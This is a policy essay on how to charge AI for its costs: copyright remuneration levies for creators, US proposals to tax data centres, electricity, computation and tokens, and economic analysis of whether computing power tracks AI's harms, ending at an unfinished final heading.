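Some rightsholders think a levy is unnecessary because AI companies can buy licences. Kupferschmid's *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (2026) takes this position for the Copyright Alliance, an American group. The German internet industry association, eco, also sees little need for new rules, though for different reasons. Its *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog der Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe „KI und Urheberrecht“* (2026) calls the existing EU framework balanced.

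The deals Warner and Universal have signed show that a market exists and that some works have a price. A large rightsholder can also refuse an offer and wait for a better one, which it could not do under a compulsory levy without an opt-out.

But a licensing market for large catalogues may not extend to creators with small ones. Suppose a photographer's pictures are worth €5 to an AI company, but finding the photographer and agreeing a contract costs €50. The company will not make an offer. It can, however, license a million songs from one record company in a single negotiation. Open Future adds that licensing also leaves out small AI developers, because most deals are between the largest companies on each side.

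Collecting societies could reduce these costs by licensing many authors' works together. But Senftleben says a collecting society may manage the rights without having the digital files, while publishers and record companies can hand over the files as soon as they sign a contract. An AI company may therefore prefer to deal with a publisher or record company.

The Dutch language model GPT-NL is a test of voluntary payment, because its developers use only licensed material. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *GPT-NL respects copyright* argues that they have in effect recreated a levy by contract, but with too few participants to raise enough money. A contract cannot compel the large commercial developers, which have most of the revenue, to join. The argument is convincing about who would pay, but it doesn't establish how much.

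Senftleben's preferred compromise combines a levy with licences. Every author who belongs to a collecting society would receive a basic payment, but could give it up to license their works individually or keep them out of training. Authors could also compare the basic payment with their share of a publisher's deal. If the levy would have paid an author €100 and their share of the deal is €20, they would know to complain.

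### Would the money reach creators?

The author in this example may receive less than €20. Many creators have transferred their rights to a publisher, label or film studio, some for a single fee. Senftleben fears that a company could label an AI deal a "data supply agreement" and then argue that the author's contract promises a share of licence income only. Authors could go to court, but research he cites found that many do not enforce their rights because they fear producers will stop hiring them.

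In October 2026, his Amsterdam colleague Elena Izyumenko published a paper on this problem, *A Human Right to AI Remuneration?*. The European Parliament had described copyright infringement by AI companies as a violation of creators' fundamental rights. Izyumenko replies that the human right of authors differs from the property right of copyright owners (Rijo, 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*). The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966 protects an author's interests in their own work. If a label owns the copyright, stronger copyright may make the label richer without helping the songwriter.

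A compulsory levy can deal with part of this objection. Open Future would give creators a claim they cannot sign away and would reserve part of the money for authors and performers. Senftleben would also let only a collecting society bring the claim, so authors would not have to confront their publishers. Performers receive the same share of the French private copying levy as producers, which suggests that such rules can work.

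A levy does not ensure that creators receive much. In France, most recipients get only small sums from the private copying levy. Izyumenko finds weaknesses both in a general AI levy for culture and in a separate right to payment for each creator.

Collecting societies also have an interest in the outcome. Cornelißen notes that they would deduct their costs from a large new source of income. A senior official of the German authors' society VG Wort outlined a payment for AI output a year before the government's proposal, though he described it as his personal opinion. The societies' experience is useful, but it would be better if someone else decided how much they may deduct.

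### How many songs did the machine replace?

It is difficult to tell how much human work AI output replaces, because a provider's records don't show what customers would have done without the service. Suppose a café owner generates 100 background tracks with an AI service. If the owner would otherwise have bought 100 tracks from a music library at €20 each, composers and their publishers have lost €2,000 in sales, but if the owner would have played no music, the composers and publishers have lost nothing.

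Drexl answers that a flat-rate levy requires no proof that a model trained on a particular song or that its output lost the songwriter a particular sale. This is a good reason to prefer a levy to thousands of lawsuits. As with private copying, though, legislators cannot set the size of the levy just by presuming that some harm exists. If the levy were too high, providers would probably raise their prices. The German government warns that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less available.

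If a new band copies the general style of an older one and takes some of its audience, the older band has no right to compensation. It is not obvious why, in principle, an AI company should pay for doing the same thing.

Senftleben and Drexl reply that AI companies depend on human work in a way that an ordinary competitor does not. Both think the companies will keep needing it, because AI output would deteriorate if people stopped producing new works to train on. Drexl thinks models could even collapse. In his slides, Drexl (2025) concludes that anyone who wants to promote AI must promote human creativity.

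The argument would be stronger with an explanation of why AI companies won't pay for new human work voluntarily. One possible reason is that a new novel or news report becomes available to every developer, even those that paid nothing for it, so each would prefer to let the others pay. A compulsory levy would solve that problem.

But this argument supports paying for future work, which is closer to Mistral's fund than to compensation for works that AI companies have already used. It would also justify the levy only while AI companies need new human work. But creators who lose business to AI would presumably want compensation most if the companies no longer needed them.

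## Which proposals would tax chips, data centres or computation?

AI may also harm people other than creators. People who live near data centres complain about noise and rising electricity bills, and many workers fear for their jobs. Lawmakers in the United States have responded with proposals to tax the hardware that runs AI or the computation it performs.

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, sorts the options by what they charge and who pays. Ten of the taxes fall on data centres and two on chips. The others fall on data, on AI companies and their products, on employers who automate, or on business and wealth in general. These are the levy bases closest to computation:

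| Levy base | Form of the charge | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales tax on computer equipment, tariff on imported chips, fee on exported chips | Data centre operators, importers or exporters |
| Data centre revenue | Percentage of what a data centre earns | Operators |
| Electricity | Sum per kilowatt-hour | Operators |
| Computation | Sum per chip-hour or operation, or percentage of the price of computing time | Operators or their customers |
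| Tokens | Percentage of their value, or a sum per token | AI companies or their customers |

A token is a small unit of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces, and AI companies often bill large customers by the token.

A chip tax is the closest equivalent to the tape recorder levy. The buyer pays once, and the amount does not depend on how much the chip is used. A tariff applies only to imported chips, while an export fee applies only to exported ones and so does not charge for domestic computation.

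A tax on computation itself would count chip-hours or operations. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, is promoting a "compute tax", and the economist Simon Johnson has called one a sensible way to slow automation, as Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, reports with dismay. But the most detailed American plans charge for something that companies already record, such as revenue or electricity. Three of them show how much the designs differ:

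| | Wyden's plan | Virginia's surtax | Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy base | Data centre revenue | Electricity | Token value or AI revenue |
| Rate | "Low single-digit" percentage | 1.1 cents per kWh | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment |
| Who pays first | Data centre operators | Data centre operators | Companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models |
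| Status in early December 2026 | Proposal | In force until mid-2028 | In committee |
| Harm | Energy prices, strained local resources, job losses | None in the text; residents complain about noise, pollution, energy and water | Mass unemployment |
| Use of the money | Undecided, with priority for people whom AI's economic changes hurt | State's general budget | Public jobs programme |

### Wyden's tax on data centre revenue

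Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published his plan to tax data centres on 6 August 2026. The *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, 2026) would tax gross receipts, meaning revenue before costs are deducted. It would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments, and small local operators that do not sell to "hyperscalers", the companies such as Amazon and Meta that run the largest data centres.

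Most operators would also get relief for older equipment, because the staff date the start of the current boom to the end of 2023. If a data centre held $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by a fifth.

A company that runs its own AI on its own servers receives no payment for the computing that could be taxed. The staff would therefore estimate a minimum revenue from the data centre's costs. They would add part of the cost of buildings and equipment to the year's rent, wages and electricity, and then add a profit margin. Suppose the costs come to $80 million and the margin is 15%. The company would be taxed on $92 million and owe $2.76 million at a 3% rate, even if the data centre had no outside customers. This rule might apply to companies with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, and to data centres that mainly serve a customer spending at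 least $2 billion a year on such services.

The plan would also end several tax breaks for new data centres, including bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. The next step was a set of proposals on wages and data centres, which the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announced on 23 October. Bramwell's *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (2026) reports that one of these proposals combines the excise tax with the loss of tax breaks.

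### Virginia's tax on electricity

Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, already collects a tax on the electricity they use. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026, and the first payments were due in September. It covers electricity that data centres generate themselves as well as what they buy, so an operator cannot avoid the tax by installing its own gas turbines.

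The state keeps no more than $600 million a year and refunds the rest, after administrative costs, to operators in proportion to the tax they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, collections reach the cap when data centres use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If they used 80 billion, they would pay $880 million and get about $280 million back, for an effective rate of 0.75 cents. One operator could still save money by using less, but the industry as a whole would pay no additional tax on use above about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, which is odd for a tax meant to discourage electricity use.

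Virginia adopted the surtax as part of a deal that kept its sales tax exemption for data centre equipment until 2035. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* estimates that the exemption costs about three times the most the surtax can raise, or about $1.8 billion a year against $600 million. It notes that the deal was essentially what industry lobbyists wanted, but still regards the surtax as a reasonable proxy for the harm that data centres do. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* suggests that the deal could become an example for other states.

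A federal bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas estimates the charge would raise $1.76 billion a year, which could pay for affordable housing, public lands, infrastructure and hazardous waste cleanup.

### Casar's tax on tokens

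Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 6 August, and the House referred it to two committees. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, the tax would start at 2% of the market value of the tokens a company processes or 3% of its AI revenue plus certain dealings with related companies, whichever is higher. Both rates would rise once unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, passes 5%.

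For many companies, this token tax would in effect be a revenue tax. If a company sells $100 million of tokens at market price, the tax is $2 million when calculated on tokens and $3 million when calculated on revenue, and the company pays the larger amount. The token calculation matters when a company gives AI away. A free chatbot might process tokens worth $100 million and earn only $20 million from subscriptions. Its owner would owe $2 million, instead of the $600,000 due on revenue.

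The double calculation also addresses the difficulty of defining a token. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the think tank American Action Forum, asks how anyone would identify a single token, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar says that taxing the higher of the two amounts stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining the token. Companies could still argue about which revenue comes from AI.

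The money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and charities to employ people in child care, housing, infrastructure and other work. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) also describes a rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that uses such a model to reduce workforce costs would owe the tax itself. That ties the tax closely to the harm, but a tax inspector would have to decide why a company installed the software.

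### Correcting harm, replacing wage taxes and paying compensation

Supporters of these taxes often combine aims that call for different designs. A corrective tax has to match the harm, but it can work however the government spends the money. A tax meant to replace lost revenue from taxes on wages should be large and steady, so its base should shrink as little as possible. A tax meant to compensate people for a loss, like the private copying levy, has to raise as much as they lost, and the money has to reach them.

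The first two aims conflict, as Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. Suppose companies buy $100 billion of computing a year and the government adds a 10% tax. If they cut their purchases by half, the tax has slowed AI but raises only $5 billion. If they cut by 2%, it raises $9.8 billion but has hardly slowed AI. Casar wants a tax to slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme. It can do some of both, but the more it slows job losses, the less money it raises for the programme.

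Wyden's plan cites harms to neighbours as well as workers, but he says his priority for the money is people hurt by AI's economic effects. A family with a higher electricity bill might therefore get nothing. In Virginia the money goes to the general budget, so residents near data centres have no particular claim on it. Casar's bill is clearer about who should benefit, but it would fund new jobs and training rather than replace lost wages.

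It is uncertain how much wage-tax revenue might need replacing. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) report in *The future of tax policy* that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, counters that economic growth enlarges the whole tax base. It calculates that labour's share of income, about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, and no fall close to that size appears in 73 years of data. But past automation left people plenty of work that machines could not do, so this record may be a poor guide if AI can do most of that work.

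Gordon and Patel cite a study by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner that supports part of ITIF's case. AI reduces projected federal debt by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP after three decades in all of the study's scenarios, including one where automation displaces millions of workers. Growth more than makes up for lost wage taxes, though debt still rises well above today's level.

If a firm replaces an employee paid $60,000 with an AI service that costs $20,000, the government loses about $9,200 in payroll taxes, plus the worker's income tax. A 3% charge on the AI service would raise $600. The rate would have to be about 46% to replace the payroll taxes alone.

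The firm's profit rises by about $44,000, and the 21% federal corporate tax on that is also about $9,200. This supports the argument in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, that existing taxes will capture much of the gain. But competition may force the firm to pass its savings on to customers, and many large companies pay far less than 21%. Ramzanali cites effective rates of 2.4% for Microsoft and 7.9% for Alphabet, Google's parent. Gordon and Patel conclude that the government should tax income from capital more effectively instead of inventing a tax on AI.

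### Matching the base to the aim

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, Carnegie Mellon University, July 2026) gives the most systematic account of how to choose a tax base. It names three purposes for an AI tax: correcting harm, redistributing costs and gains, and paying for government oversight of AI. It treats lost payroll taxes as an additional reason to tax AI. As a general rule, it recommends that a corrective tax fall on something close to the harmful activity, while a tax that redistributes gains can fall on profits or revenue.

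They compare three ways to charge for the resources that data centres use:

1. A tax on tokens, or on the connections through which customers use a model, covers everyday use but misses most of the computation that trains new models. It may also encourage companies to build their own AI instead of buying it.
2. A tax on purchases of computing time covers both training and use. But a company with its own data centre buys nothing, so this tax rewards large companies for owning everything themselves.
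3. A tax on electricity and water covers all the work in the building, whoever owns it. It also charges for work unrelated to AI, and reaches the AI developer only if the operator raises prices.

Faivre and Cen think only a charge per unit, such as chip-hours, would close the gap in the second option, because work a company does for itself has no price. Wyden's minimum revenue is another answer, since it sets a price based on costs. It requires more paperwork than metering use, but it can distinguish an expensive new chip from a cheap old one.

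Taxing the electricity that data centres use encourages operators to use less, while taxing the capacity they reserve encourages steady, predictable demand. This may matter more to neighbours, because a utility that builds for demand that never arrives may spread the cost over everyone's bills. Ohio addresses this risk without a tax, by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years.

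On lost jobs, Faivre and Cen look at the wider effects of replacing workers, such as lower payroll tax revenue and greater demand for public support, rather than counting the replacement itself as an externality. They consider taxing businesses' use of AI, since that use displaces workers, but warn that the tax would also fall on AI that helps people do their jobs. They doubt that a tax is suitable at all for privacy and discrimination, because it could suggest that a company may violate people's rights if it pays. They do not recommend any one tax.

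The three purposes are helpful, but they make it easy to justify almost any AI tax. A tax that discourages a harmful activity counts as corrective, and one that doesn't still raises money for something useful. A legislature still has to decide which result would count as failure.

### Should governments tax a business input?

Most economists' objections start from a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people consume but not the goods and services businesses use to produce it. Albrecht applies this to computing, an input to products from new drugs to weather forecasts.

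Suppose a law firm can check a contract with AI for $100 or by hand for $110. A 20% tax on computing raises the AI price to $120, so the firm does the work by hand. This wastes $10, and the government collects nothing. If the tax were on the client's bill, the firm would still choose the cheaper method, and the government would collect the tax.

A tax on inputs can also build up through several stages of production. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, objects that the final burden then depends arbitrarily on how many stages a product goes through. This is a strong objection to a tax on every sale between businesses, but it applies less to Wyden's plan, which would charge only data centre operators. Their business customers still could not reclaim the tax the way they can reclaim VAT.

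The theorem assumes competitive markets without externalities, a government that can set any taxes on final goods, and either no pure profits or a full tax on them. None of these assumptions holds in the United States, which has no federal VAT. This gives supporters of input taxes some serious replies, though it does not make every input tax a good idea.

The simplest reply is that using AI can harm other people. If checking the contract with AI costs others $15 through pollution and higher electricity bills, the true cost of the AI method is $115, and the firm should do the work by hand. A tax that reflects this cost improves production.

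Supporters also point out that labour is an input that governments already tax heavily. If $15 of the $110 for manual work is payroll tax, the work itself costs only $95, less than the AI. The tax system then pushes the firm towards the more expensive method. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Bill Gates makes this argument for taxing tokens and robots. Casar says his bill would help cancel the tax break for automating a job. Albrecht accepts that the tax code penalises labour but would correct that directly. Lower payroll taxes would be the cleaner solution, but the government would have to find the money elsewhere.

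As a compromise, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI services sold to consumers, including by the token, but exempting sales to businesses. (Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.) They compare a tax on computing hardware to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. Albrecht replies, with some justification, that a token tax with a business exemption is just an ordinary sales tax.

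A government's aims matter most when it decides whether to exempt businesses. With the exemption, a consumer who asks a chatbot for a recipe would pay the tax, while a company that replaces its call centre with AI would not. That suits a government that wants revenue without distorting production, but not one that wants to slow job losses, since most of those come from businesses using AI. Casar would have to give up much of his purpose to adopt the economists' advice.

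Korinek and Lockwood would change their advice if AI systems one day ran companies and reinvested nearly everything they earned. Little income would then reach human workers, shareholders or consumers, so a consumption tax would miss most of the economy. Governments might have to tax the resources that AI systems accumulate.

Critics also doubt that the tax would raise enough to justify the damage. Albrecht quotes Korinek as saying that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money". A tax on a narrow base needs a high rate, and doubling the rate roughly quadruples the waste. The computer scientist Serena Booth, who supports Casar's bill, replies that the tax will raise little only if predictions of mass job losses prove wrong, in which case the country won't need the money. Her argument is a good defence of a tax that starts low and rises with unemployment, but it depends on AI spending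 growing along with the job losses.

The damage from a modest measure may be small too. A bill by Senator Mark Warner would end bonus depreciation for many AI data centres. Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation, which opposes taxes aimed at AI, estimate that the bill would shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. They estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion after allowing for the smaller economy, mostly by collecting tax earlier. They did not estimate the effect of Wyden's additional tax on revenue, which could do more harm.

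### Could computation deserve a subsidy?

The logic of corrective taxes also implies that a government should subsidise an activity that benefits people outside the transaction. Albrecht suggests two ways computation could do this. Chipmakers learn by making more chips, and that knowledge may reduce costs for their competitors and for later buyers. Computing, like electricity, also leads to inventions in other industries, and neither the chipmaker nor the data centre collects the value of those inventions.

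He says Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, may keep most of what it learns, in which case there is no external benefit. He is also generally sceptical of arguments from externalities, because people can claim an externality for anything. He concludes only that economic theory doesn't obviously favour a tax over a subsidy.

ITIF argues that AI could help raise American productivity growth from a projected 1.4% a year to the rates of the 1960s, which were often above 3%. That gain would be enormous, but most of it may not be external. If a firm pays $300 for AI that saves it $1,000 on accounting, it has reason to buy the AI without a subsidy. Lautz and colleagues make a better argument for external benefits, citing a large economic literature which shows that most of the value of new technology goes to people other than the innovators.

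Suppose a dollar of computing does 3 cents of harm to people near the data centre and brings 5 cents of benefit to other industries. If a government can use only one policy, it should subsidise computing by 2 cents. With a second policy, it can charge 3 cents for the local harm and support the wider benefits separately, for example by funding research. Operators then have a reason to build where they do less damage. People near the data centre would also prefer this, since benefits to other industries do not reduce their electricity bills.

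Nobody has measured either side of this calculation for computing as a whole, so it is hard to defend a particular corrective rate, whether positive or negative. This matters less for a tax on a specific local cost, such as a new power line, because a utility can price that cost.

### Who would bear a compute tax?

Wyden's staff say that the largest technology companies would bear most of the tax and that it would not stop them from building. Whether both claims are true depends partly on how much time passes.

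Suppose a data centre rents out chips at $3 an hour and is full at that price. A 3% tax takes 9 cents of that. If the data centre raised its price to $3.09, some customers would leave and chips would sit idle, so at first it keeps charging $3 and earns $2.91 after tax. But if a company needs at least $2.95 an hour after tax to justify building another data centre, it will wait until the price reaches about $3.04. As demand grows, the shortage of new data centres raises prices, and customers gradually bear part of the tax.

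The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a tax on revenue could take all of a data centre's profit. In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, Michel (2026) considers a data centre with $220 million in revenue and a 15% profit margin, or $33 million in profit. A 3% tax on revenue would take $6.6 million, a fifth of that profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes would already take 80% of the profit, nothing would be left. At a 10% margin, total taxes would exceed the profit in four of the 12 places he examines.

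His arithmetic is right if the operator cannot raise its prices, and it shows why a tax on revenue is hardest on companies with thin margins. But this is a worst case. If all operators owe the tax and customers have few alternatives, customers will bear much of the $6.6 million through higher prices. The operator could probably also deduct the tax from its taxable profit, which would reduce its federal income tax by about $1.4 million and leave it with a small profit even in Santa Clara.

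If customers do pay, the higher costs would discourage smaller firms in particular from using AI, ITIF argues. Faivre and Cen also worry that the burden could fall on small companies and people with low incomes. They add that corrective taxes often work by raising prices so that customers use less of the harmful product. Higher prices would therefore suit a tax meant to reduce computing, but would be a drawback in one meant to make hyperscalers pay for retraining.

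Workers could also bear part of the tax. Albrecht argues that investors can easily put their money elsewhere, so a tax on AI hardware would reduce investment and eventually wages. The argument is most convincing where AI makes workers more productive. If AI replaces them instead, less investment in it could protect their wages for a time, as supporters of the tax hope.

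## How closely does computing power track the harms of AI?

A tax on computation can only reduce harms that depend on how much computing people use. Computing power is a rough proxy for harm, as storage capacity was for copying. People can use the same chips to write advertisements, search for a new drug or train a more powerful model. Computing power also tracks some harms much more closely than others.

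### Electricity, jobs, creative work and dangerous models

The harm from local electricity and water use follows computation fairly closely, because every operation uses power and produces heat that the operator has to remove. But newer chips do more operations with the same power. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that the computation used to train notable models doubles about every five months, while the power needed doubles about once a year. At that rate, computation grows about 5.3-fold a year. If a fixed charge per operation matched the harm from this year's electricity use, the total charge on next year's models would be 5.3 times as high for twice the power. That would be more than two and a half times too high, or somewhat less if training runs have also become longer and so use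 more energy at the same power.

The harm also depends on location. A data centre near power plants with spare capacity and plentiful water harms its neighbours much less than an identical one in a region that has to build new power lines. A national charge per operation would tax both at the same rate. TaxProf Blog observes that the harms are concentrated in particular regions, and suggests that states could also charge for water use and other environmental harms.

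Job losses follow computation much less closely. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes how AI companies get better results by using more computing to let a model work longer on a task. The amount of computing therefore depends largely on how hard the task is for the AI, which has little to do with how many people used to do it. Suppose an AI service answers 1,000 routine customer questions with $1 of computing, replacing about two weeks of work at a call centre, while a team of AI agents uses $10,000 of computing on a mathematical problem that nobody was paid to solve. A 10% charge would collect 10 cents on the customer service work and $1,000 on the mathematics. The charge would also be the same whether the AI helped an employee or replaced one.

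Computing power is also a poor measure of harm to creative workers. An AI service can write a whole novel with less computation than it needs for a few minutes of film, yet the novel may compete with a professional author's work while the film may be a birthday greeting. Storage capacity had the same flaw as a basis for copying levies. A copied book takes up a tiny fraction of the space of a copied film, but French rightsholders value the book at €0.41 and an hour of film at only about two and a half times as much.

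Some of this work also happens outside data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, reports in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the leading models. An illustrator can therefore lose a commission to a picture made on a gaming PC, which a tax on data centres would not cover. A chip tax would cover the graphics card, but everyone who bought one to play games would also pay it.

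Computing power seems to be a better measure of risks from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks, because those models have usually taken the most computation to train. California's 2025 AI safety law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But a disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has made this measure harder to defend. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote on 4 December that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records.

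backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training. backslashN calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter thought that Anthropic's strongest models had probably used more. A threshold of 10^26 may therefore still cover the top models while missing others that were recently at the frontier.

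### One rate for users who cause different harm

A government that can charge only one rate can still choose the best one available. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the rule for congested facilities such as roads. If all users cause the same harm, a charge equal to that harm works perfectly. If they cause different harm but pay the same charge, the best rate is an average of the harms, weighted by how strongly each user's demand responds to the price. For two users:

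*best rate = (harm A × response A + harm B × response B) ÷ (response A + response B)*

Here "harm" means the harm from one more unit, and "response" means how many units a user gives up when the price rises by $1.

Suppose a weather service and an AI laboratory both rent chips by the hour. The weather service harms nobody, while the laboratory does $10 of harm to other people for each hour it uses. When the price rises by $1, the weather service gives up three hours and the laboratory gives up one. The best levy rate is (0 × 3 + 10 × 1) ÷ (3 + 1), or $2.50 an hour.

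The rule works because only one in four of the hours that users give up would have been harmful, so each hour given up prevents $2.50 of harm on average. The charge is worth raising until the next hour given up would have been worth $2.50 to its user after paying for the computing. The table compares different charges, assuming that both users keep responding at the same rate and rent enough hours to cut back this far.

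| Charge per hour | Harm avoided | Value users lose | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 for both | $25 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| $5 for both | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| $10 for both | $100 | $200 | −$100 |
| $10 for the laboratory only | $100 | $50 | $50 |

The best single rate is too high for the weather service, which should pay nothing, and too low for the laboratory, which should pay $10. It achieves only a quarter of the gain that separate rates would. Charging the simple average of the two harms, $5, would produce no net gain, because the loss of the weather service's harmless work would offset the benefit of reducing the laboratory's harm. But if the laboratory responded to the tax three times as strongly as the weather service, the best single rate would be $7.50 and would achieve three quarters of the possible gain. Setting the rate therefore requires knowing how strongly each user responds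 to the tax, as well as how much harm each does.

Nobody has measured these responses for computing, but there are reasons to think the laboratories building the most capable models respond weakly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a charge made computing 10% more expensive and Anthropic kept to its planned spending, then at that rate of growth it would reach its planned level of computing about 25 days late.

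In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the leading AI laboratories accounted for less than half of AI computing power, though it expected Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares to grow quickly. If the other users do less harm and respond more strongly to prices, Diamond's rule gives a low rate for everyone, even if the laboratories do a great deal of harm.

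Struyven (2012) explains in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, a set of course notes on Diamond's paper, that the best rate can even be zero or negative when users also respond to congestion. A road toll might deter careful drivers and leave more room for reckless ones, who don't mind the toll but hate traffic jams. Something similar could happen with AI chips while demand exceeds supply. If a charge makes a university give up its chips, a laboratory on the waiting list may get them, leaving total computation unchanged.

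### The same result takes less computing each year

Even a well-chosen tax rate per operation would soon be out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell about 13-fold a year on average. The decline typically slowed from a rate of 75-fold a year when an AI system first reached a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

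Other estimates vary a lot by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall in price for one set of mathematics problems and only a 3.2-fold fall for another. These estimates also track prices rather than the number of operations. A price can fall because chips get cheaper or because an AI company accepts a lower profit, and neither would reduce what the company owes under a charge per operation.

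Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, come closer to counting operations, though only for training. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale and fitted this equation:

*capability = k × log(training operations) + b*

In this equation, *k* is how much extra computing helps, and *b* is the quality of the training methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. On average, *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

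That estimate of six is very uncertain. Two of the LLaMA families give yearly factors of about four and five, while the third gives 20, and the full range runs from one to 50. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a much lower figure from models trained with public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year. The models were tiny by current standards, and the tests covered only the first stage of training, so the figure for leading models may well be higher.

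Suppose a government charges for all AI computing at a rate that comes to $10 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, and collects $1 billion in the first year. The table applies the sixfold gain to the computation needed to train a model this capable. Its figures for total computation use Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and assume that operators use the same share of that capacity each year.

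| Year | Operations for the same capability | Charge on that model | Revenue from all computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $1.7 million | $2.6 billion |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $280,000 | $6.8 billion |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $46,000 | $17.6 billion |

Revenue rises more than 17-fold in three years, while the charge on the original capability almost disappears. At Patel and Han's slower rate, about $1.5 million of the $10 million charge would remain. These results could reasonably satisfy a finance ministry but not a safety regulator.

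The French levy rate for floppy disks would have been far too high if applied to a modern phone. Over time, each computing operation uses less electricity but contributes more to what a model can do, so a fixed charge per operation could become too high for the electricity used and too low for the capability gained.

Operations may also be the wrong unit for AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of agent capacity includes chips' memory and their connections to other chips, which a count of operations leaves out. On these figures, a fixed charge per operation would have fallen by over 40% per unit of agent capacity that year.

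### Raising the rate each year

A government could index the charge by raising the rate as efficiency improves. To keep the charge on the original capability at $10 million, it would have to multiply the rate by six every year. A charge that started at 3% of the price of computing would reach 108% after two years if that price stayed the same. A weather service whose simulations took as many operations as before would then pay 36 times the original charge.

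The government would also have to know how fast efficiency was improving. Over two years, the range that Ho and colleagues found would justify anything from leaving the tax rate unchanged to multiplying it by 2,500. Full indexing may not be worth the trouble, because it is hard to discourage a capability by taxing data centres if people can run it on their home computers a year later.

A tax set as a percentage of the price of computing or AI services, like the one in Wyden's plan, needs no index for operations, but it still shrinks when the same result becomes cheaper. Suppose a firm pays $20,000 a year for an AI service that replaces a clerk, and a 10% tax brings in $2,000. If the price falls 13-fold over the next year, the tax on the same work falls to $154. The clerk has still lost the job, and more firms can afford to replace their clerks at the lower price.

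### Testing what a model can do

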